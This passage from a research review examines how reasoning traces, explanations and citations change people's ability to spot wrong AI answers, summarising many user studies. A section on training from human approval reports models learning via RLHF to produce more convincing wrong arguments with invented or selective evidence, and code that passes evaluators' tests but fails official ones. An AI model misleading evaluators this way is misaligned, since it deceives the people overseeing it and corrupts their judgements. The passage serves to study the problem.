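| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, presumably because they could compare it with their own. The paper's introduction suggests that traces and summaries help readers familiar with the problem most. Of the four kinds of explanation, the summary did help them most, but the trace did much worse. The introduction also recommends two-sided explanations for readers who aren't confident that they can solve the problem. Those who thought they might solve it did do best with two-sided explanations, but those who couldn't solve it did slightly better with the raw trace. Of the answers this last group accepted, 43.9% were wrong with the trace, compared with 45.9% with two-sided explanations.

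These comparisons are even less certain than the main results. Palod and colleagues don't report how many judgments each percentage is based on, but 61.5% could be as few as 8 out of 13. People also rated their own familiarity, so the groups may differ in overconfidence as well as knowledge.

### When a trace seems to help

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces. The one-sided explanations had the highest share even though they came from DeepSeek V3 and couldn't have recorded how R1 reached its answer.

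People who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% for people who found it unhelpful, but they judged a smaller share correctly, only 55.8% compared with 66.7%.

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.20 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.82 |

The group with traces was relatively good overall at telling right answers from wrong ones, but people were poor at it when they felt the trace had explained the answer and much better when they felt it hadn't. Perhaps they took a confused or unconvincing trace as a sign that something was wrong. This would fit Arcuschin and colleagues' view that traces are better for ruling answers out than for confirming them.

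Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have rated it as more helpful because they had accepted the answer, or less helpful because they had rejected it. The results show that a reader's feeling of having understood the reasoning is a poor sign that the answer is right, but they don't show that making a trace easier to follow would make readers worse at spotting errors.

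### Arguments on both sides

For the two-sided explanations, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be. In one example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral using a symmetry rule. V3 argued against the answer by saying that someone might misapply the rule, get a sign wrong, or forget a factor of one half, but the solution contained none of these mistakes. Such a list could make readers doubt a right answer for no good reason, though the explanations could still help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if the arguments against wrong answers were more specific.

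In this experiment, people shown two-sided explanations accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. In the regression, this was statistically significantly lower than with one-sided explanations, but not than with the raw trace or the answer alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a similar idea on 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose own answers were right for three of the four, but only half of the participants first read one argument for each option.

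People who had read the arguments answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit from the arguments in their planned tests, and neither group beat the 75% that people would have got by always choosing the model's answer. On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

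The arguments seem mostly to have made people defer to the model less, rather than helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. By the end of the conversation, people who had read the arguments had typically raised their odds on the model's answer to about 3 times the original level, compared with about 5 times for people who had not. A planned test found no sign that the arguments widened the gap between how people responded to right and wrong answers. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average.

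The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Recchia and colleagues let everyone question the model. Questioning may have helped people without any prepared arguments. In 40 of the 72 cases where a participant answered correctly although the model's answer was wrong, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, combined information from different replies, or both.

If arguments against an answer mainly make people more cautious, they should be most useful to people who are too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason had their assistant give reasons against its own advice when a user's trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low. They report that this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. But the method depended on users reporting their trust after every problem. Attempts to estimate trust from behavior alone were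 not accurate enough to tell when it was high or low.

### When an explanation mainly increases acceptance

Palod and colleagues cite other experiments that found the pattern described in their abstract. In work by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations.

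*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 320 people. Participants read facts about a student or an adult and predicted whether the student would pass a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three-quarters also saw an explanation whose wording was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o had to give its prediction before explaining it, so these were post-hoc explanations rather than traces.

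The explanations did not significantly change how many predictions people got right, but people followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive wording had a similar but less certain effect. With the extreme wording, reliance seemed to drop again, perhaps because people found that wording unconvincing. People also took longer to decide, although the times varied widely.

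In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at GPT-4o's right and wrong predictions. People's reliance on the wrong ones rose as much as their reliance on the right ones, and in some conditions more, so the explanations may have made people slightly worse at telling the two apart. The share of people who did better than GPT-4o was 30.0% with the prediction alone and 31.2% with neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive versions. These differences were not statistically significant.

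The type of problem may explain why these results look worse than those for traces on exam questions. A wrong solution to a physics problem often contains a wrong step, which a reader might notice. But two students with the same age, study time and absences can get different results, so an explanation of a wrong prediction may contain no mistake. The explanation can still make the prediction sound more certain than it is.

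A well-written explanation for a false claim can also mislead people. Si and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2024 paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Palod and colleagues describe their two-sided explanations as similar to the contrastive ones in that paper. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

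Language models that grade answers seem to have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 such models with signal detection measures. Plausible explanations lowered the rate at which the models rejected correct answers by about 11 percentage points, and lowered the rate for wrong answers by a similar amount. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them slightly more likely to reject answers, so the content of the explanations mattered. These results may not apply to people, but they show how accepting more correct answers can hide a loss in error detection.

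### Flawed steps and confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in a model's reasoning, rather than whether they notice wrong answers. The study used 800 participants and 400 moral scenarios, each consisting of an image and a short text. For each scenario, a model gave reasoning that ended in a verdict that the behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some examples, and in the others they removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. Each participant saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

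| Reasoning | Flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Discrimination can be calculated here with the same formula, using flagging in place of accepting. Comparing each type of flawed reasoning with intact reasoning gives a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and only 0.7 for missing steps. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in reasoning that models wrote without any tampering.

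Park and colleagues argue that trust depends mainly on whether people agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but trust fell by about a full point when the reasoning contained contradictions or invented details. People who flagged an error also tended to report less trust, as they should. The evidence of blind trust is stronger for missing steps, which most people overlooked and which reduced trust by less than half a point.

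The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly", neutral ones used words such as "likely", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The confident tone lowered the odds that a reader would flag an error to about 0.61 times the odds with the neutral tone. If half of readers flagged an error in the neutral version, about 38% would flag one in the confident version. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, so a survey that asked only about trust would not have detected this drop.

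Park and colleagues say the confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But their estimate combines results for flawed and intact reasoning, so people may also have wrongly flagged intact reasoning less often. In that case, confident wording would have made them more accepting overall without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Separate results for flawed and intact reasoning would show which explanation is right.

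The layout of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had produced in six formats. The researchers inserted a single error into some of the examples. A false alarm was a report of an error in an example that had none.

| Format | False alarms | Error located | Favorite of |
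|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then steps | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then steps | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The most popular format was a plan followed by steps, but people found errors much more reliably in plain steps. The largest group said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, but that format had the highest rate of false alarms.

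The differences in false alarms could easily be due to chance. Each person judged one example per format, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are probably 2 of 26 and 5 of 24. The differences in locating errors are larger, but the formats weren't tested on the same mix of problems, because Lim and colleagues inserted errors into only two of the formats for one of the three question sets.

The plain steps were also part of GPT-5's visible reply, written on request and averaging about four steps. A raw trace can be far longer and includes false starts, so an error in it may be harder to find. *ReTrace* (2025) does use raw traces, and compares how they and two interactive visualizations affect comprehension, trust and workload. But every participant saw the reasoning in some form, so we can't tell from the study whether a raw trace is better than no trace.

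## How citations change readers' judgement

A reader can see a whole reasoning trace on the screen but has to follow a citation to see the evidence. If the answer "Grover Cleveland" is wrong but has a link after it, a reader who opens the page and looks for the name may catch the mistake. Someone who takes the link itself as a sign that the answer is well founded may instead become more confident in the wrong answer. Several large studies of citations measured trust or preference, so they provide little evidence about whether people catch errors.

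### Valid and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one, or five citations. To find citations, the study's website put the finished answer into a Google search and took the top results, so the cited pages played no part in producing it. Some participants instead got random citations, which the website took from other people's questions.

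Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. In a regression that controlled for demographics, answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none, and random citations scored 0.27 lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 higher than none. Judging from the group sizes and the spread of ratings, the standard error of that difference is around 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The only direct test compared answers without citations to answers whose random citations people had checked. The checked answers scored slightly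 lower (7.55 compared with 7.73), and the difference was not significant.

Even the gap between random and valid citations is hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, so people couldn't tell a random one from a valid one unless they hovered the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only about one answer in ten, so each discovery of a random citation would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points to produce the whole gap. The average of 7.55 for checked random citations is much too high for that. The gap may partly reflect chance differences between the two groups of people. Ding and colleagues also analyzed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all of these results look more certain than they are.

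Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and those who checked tended to trust the answers less. But they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues' theory predicts that doubt leads to checking, since they treat monitoring as a sign of distrust. An answer that seems strange could also lead a reader both to check it and to rate it low. For example, a reader who wrongly believes that Cleveland was president in May 1889 might distrust the answer "Harrison" and hover over its link. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to prompt a randomly chosen group to check.

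Ding and colleagues also found no significant drop in trust on the next few questions after someone checked a random citation. Either people didn't notice that the web address was unrelated to the answer, or noticing didn't lower their trust in the chatbot for long.

### One bad link among several

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people broadly representative of American adults. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They rated each answer on five 7-point scales, including how accurate and complete it seemed, and the average was the trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The researchers randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with clickable references and 814 to see the same text without them.

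References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects were statistically significant, but the effect on trust was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. References raised trust more among people without a college degree. Coloring statements according to how well other web pages supported them lowered trust by 0.16 points.

Li and Aral also tested invalid references. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the references group saw the bad version of three randomly chosen answers. Trust in these was 0.02 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.01, so people hardly reacted to the bad links, if at all.

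Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when invalid or hallucinated. But they changed only one link per answer and left any others intact. The experiment shows that people tend not to notice or mind one bad link, but it doesn't show that a list of entirely invented sources would be equally convincing.

The changes to the links also didn't alter the text of the answers, so the experiment mostly can't show whether references make people believe false statements. One answer happened to be wrong, which provides a partial test. When asked about government policies to fight inflation, Google's AI recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which fight deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer too, although the article's title pointed to the mistake. This is only one question, and there was no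 correct version of the answer to compare it with.

### Which answers people prefer

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were asking questions for their own purposes. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website questioned two anonymous models with web search, saw the responses side by side, and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models.

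They analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of pairwise contests. With an added term for a feature such as the number of citations, the formula is

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in the feature)

where the difference is on a normalized scale. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and A is one unit ahead on that scale, A should win about 55% of the time. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

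The researchers tested whether the content of the citations mattered by having a language model classify each cited page in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users, but they stress that their analysis shows only correlations. A longer answer usually makes more claims and can therefore include more citations of both kinds, so users may have been voting for the extra content. Some citations labelled "irrelevant" also come close to supporting their claim, for example when the claim goes slightly beyond what the page says, and a user could reasonably find such a page useful.

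Links aren't the only reason people prefer answers written with search. In a separate test, the researchers hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search. On requests for simple facts, people still preferred the version with search significantly more often. Across all 544 comparisons there was no significant difference, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties.

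Users also tended to favor responses that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected responses and concluded that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or not recent enough. Users who voted against these responses therefore didn't necessarily prefer less reliable sources.

### Sources and explanations with right and wrong answers

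*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people use sources and explanations when some answers are wrong.

In the first study, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants still agreed with it in 9. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources. Over both rounds, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. A participant at first accepted ChatGPT's answer, then found from the sources that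 the answer used the wrong board size.

The second study was a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with an explanation, and within each of these groups, half came with three links, so each person saw every combination once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity. Kim and colleagues reviewed the linked pages and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, including those attached to wrong answers. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

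The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. Discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) are calculated from those rates with the formulas from the previous section.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
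| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only the answer, d′ is negative because they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues based their questions on surprising facts from children's books and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more believable. The changes between rows therefore matter more than the values themselves.

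Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Explanations alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. Sources mainly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mainly made them more likely to accept both. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 points and of right answers by less than 7.

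Readers caught the most wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they saw sources with explanations. If these acceptance rates stayed the same, the combination would lead to more correct decisions overall whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, as most chatbots are on ordinary questions. Someone who mainly wants to avoid serious mistakes might still prefer sources alone.

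Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too, but 19 participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for disagreeing with Theta.

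### How often readers open the sources

Participants opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases when sources were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions with sources. The table combines responses with and without explanations and again includes d′ calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Use of sources | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
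|---|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |
| Shown but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
| At least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |

People who opened a source were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they took about twice as long (2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1). People chose whether to open a source, so some of the difference may exist because careful people open more links. Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have skimmed the page, opened one that didn't settle the question, or trusted Theta's answer over what they read.

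People who were given sources but opened none also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who were given no sources. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but if unopened links simply made any answer more convincing, we would expect the first group to have accepted more wrong answers.

How often people open sources depends on the setting. In the think-aloud study, participants checked them in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT gave any (64%), perhaps because a researcher was watching and they had to say how they were deciding. Ding and colleagues' figure of 9.8% is much lower, even though it counts hovering over a citation rather than opening the page. Some of those hovers may have been accidental. Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 58% hovered over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one, and a cursor is more likely to cross a citation by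 chance when there are five.

Li and Aral also recorded clicks, but they counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions. People shown references made on average 0.3 more clicks per answer and spent about 6 seconds longer on it. Six seconds is enough to glance at a link but rarely enough to read a page, though the average may combine a few people who read carefully with many who opened nothing.

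### Why the results seem to conflict

The three studies of trust and preference suggest that even poor citations make answers more appealing, while Kim and colleagues found that sources help people reject wrong answers. These findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified each answer. For wrong answers without explanations, adding sources raised this rating from 2.8 to 3.9 but lowered acceptance from 78.2% to 68.2%. From the ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

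Higher trust isn't always a mistake. Ding and colleagues didn't check whether ChatGPT's answers were right, and Li and Aral identified errors in only two of their nine answers. If most of the answers were right, people who trusted them more because of a citation may have judged them more accurately.

The studies also differed in the quality of their sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, someone who doubted a wrong answer could usually find accurate information by opening a link. Readers can't count on this in ordinary use, because chatbots often cite pages that don't support the claim. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might do harm by making a response look more trustworthy. None of the four studies tested this properly. Kim and colleagues varied the accuracy of the answers but used only good sources, while Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral varied the sources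 but not the accuracy.

Whether a citation helps or harms readers could depend on what share of them open the source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of readers would accept the wrong answer "Cleveland" without a link. Adding a link to a page that correctly names Harrison raises this to 66% among readers who don't open it and lowers it to 20% among those who do. If 10% of readers open the page, 61% of all readers accept the wrong answer, slightly more than without the link. If 26% open it, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 54% accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' results don't confirm that an unopened link makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. But if it does, the same accurate link could mislead a group of readers who rarely open sources and help a group who open them more often. If the page instead repeated the mistake, more readers would accept the wrong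 answer however many of them opened it.

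## Why an explained or sourced error is hard to notice, and which displays help

A reader who can't check an answer may judge it by how convincing its reasoning trace or citation looks. This helps only if right answers look convincing more often than wrong ones. We can calculate how much it helps with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

### What a convincing display is worth

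Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of its answers right, and 90% of the right answers come with a convincing trace or citation. Before looking at the display, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a convincing display multiplies those odds by

(share of right answers that look convincing) ÷ (share of wrong answers that look convincing)

| Wrong answers that look convincing | Odds after a convincing display | Chance that a convincing answer is right | Chance that an unconvincing answer is right |
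|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% | 50% |
| 20% | 18 to 1 | 95% | 33% |

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and 90% of those right answers look convincing. If 90% of the wrong answers look convincing too, a convincing display is no evidence that an answer is right, and the reader should stay 80% sure. A reader who assumes that only 20% of wrong answers look convincing will be about 95% sure, and will expect one error in every 20 convincing answers when the true rate is one in five.

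Assuming 20% might be reasonable for human writers, since someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to write a page of orderly reasoning about it. Language models can write such a page whether or not the answer is right.

The share also depends on how much the reader knows about the subject. An unconvincing display can be more informative than a convincing one. In the middle row, a convincing display raises the chance that the answer is right by only 6 percentage points, while an unconvincing one lowers it by 30.

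### Why wrong answers look convincing

Experts tend to write in ordered steps, with technical terms and a confident tone, and a language model can write the same way when it is wrong. There is fairly good evidence that people catch more errors when the text has visible flaws. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

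It is less clear that polish alone misleads people. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite explanations in a more professional style, then had three other language models judge whether the answers were correct. They measured *error verifiability*, the share of correct judgments averaged over right and wrong answers, and over answers that are easy and hard to judge without an explanation. Guessing would score 0.5. The professional style changed the score by at most 0.04 in either direction. But the original explanations were probably already fluent, so the test can't show what happens when a model polishes a clumsy one.

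Long traces and documents also take time to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people took 46 seconds to judge an answer shown with a whole article and 33 seconds with three paragraphs from it. Their overall accuracy was about the same, so the extra length slowed people down without clearly hiding errors. Palod and colleagues' participants also accepted no more wrong answers with a raw trace than with the answer alone. A better test of whether length hides errors would put the same error in a short trace and a long one.

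There is least evidence for the idea that readers take a citation marker as a sign that someone has checked the claim. They may expect this because editors and reviewers often check footnotes in books and journals. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) note in *PaperTrail* that citations can raise trust even though they are sometimes inaccurate. But the increase in trust in Li and Aral's experiment was small, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers. Even a clear increase wouldn't show that readers thought someone had checked the claim.

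### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people miss an error, the reward model can score a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one.

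Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to notice. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

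For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged each answer without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it.

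| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The first column of results covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

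Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One started out defending option A and ended up defending option B. After RLHF, the arguments were more coherent, and their invented or selective evidence was more believable. In one programming example, the RLHF model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

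Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of this. The software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

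Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but used full stories and a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that real raters often don't have time to check a long document, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. The point about raters is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer.

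The new result doesn't settle whether RLHF makes errors more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could be very persuasive when it is wrong. They also didn't retrain the programming model. They found that the software had cut about a third of the programming prompts short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming effect. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce errors people miss, but a poor guide to how often normal training does so.

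Zhu and colleagues found a similar change in Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model that others had trained. One stage of its training, *direct preference optimization*, uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues took cases where raters who saw no explanation had accepted a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem. Raters who saw the explanation rejected 71.7% of such answers from before this stage and 60.2% of those from after it. But the raters were language models, and Tulu didn't necessarily get the same problems wrong both times, so the later errors may have been harder to spot anyway.

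### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's recommendation. Its main example is a maze, where finding a way out may take a long search but following a marked path takes only moments.

Suppose solving a problem takes 10 minutes, checking the AI's explanation takes 1 minute, and 80% of answers pass the check. Someone who checks first and solves only the problems that fail will spend an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes. If the check takes 9 minutes, the average is 11 minutes, so it would be quicker to ignore the AI. In general, checking saves time if

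checking time < (share of answers that pass) × (solving time)

A failed check doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. If the marked path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out. The explanation also has to match the question. To confirm which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each, not just to the one the AI recommends.

A step in a proof is often quick to check. Anyone who knows basic algebra can confirm in seconds that 2*x* = 10 gives *x* = 5. But some steps are only claims that the work has been done, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's claim that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. To check that claim, a reader would have to produce the missing proof.

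A quoted sentence works well for checking a single fact. If a trusted source states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, that sentence is enough to verify his birthplace. A quotation works less well for checking a judgment about a whole text. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The quotation is accurate, but the review ends by calling the film terrible.

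A link to a long report may save the reader no time, even when the report supports the claim, because finding the relevant passage can take as long as looking up the answer elsewhere.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In five, people who saw the AI's explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and the AI's recommendation and confidence score didn't account for the improvement. According to Fok and Weld, these were also the only five in which the explanation let people verify the answer. The match is impressive, but they classified the explanations after the results were known. And many of the other experiments used tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend, where no explanation could have let people verify the answer.

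They consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability for a single decision, because a reader can check the dates in an unfaithful trace for Harrison as easily as in a faithful one. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

### Displays that shorten the check

Irons and colleagues compared three ways to help people check an AI's answers. Their 162 participants judged facts and summaries that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

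The table gives the average time for correct judgments. The other figures are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What readers could consult | Seconds | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
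| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

People who saw the paragraphs caught about 81% of the errors, compared with 74% for those who saw the full article and 40% for those who saw the explanation. But all three groups had a similar ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′). The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, while the paragraphs made them a little more cautious. The paragraphs' clearest benefit was therefore saving time.

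The explanation might have worked better if it had come from a real check of the answer. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The model sometimes argued against the answer anyway.

All three displays worked about equally well for short facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over the paragraphs was not statistically significant. This fits Fok and Weld's film review example, in which an accurate passage can still give the wrong impression of the whole.

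Other displays have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and do so faster. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows the evidence for an answer where it appears on the web page. In a study with 92 users, the extension raised the share of correct judgments from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds. People accepted 86% of right answers, up from 71%, and 30% of wrong ones, down from 40%. Those rates imply that d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, roughly doubled from 0.8 to 1.6. People confirmed right answers faster but took about as long as before on wrong ones.

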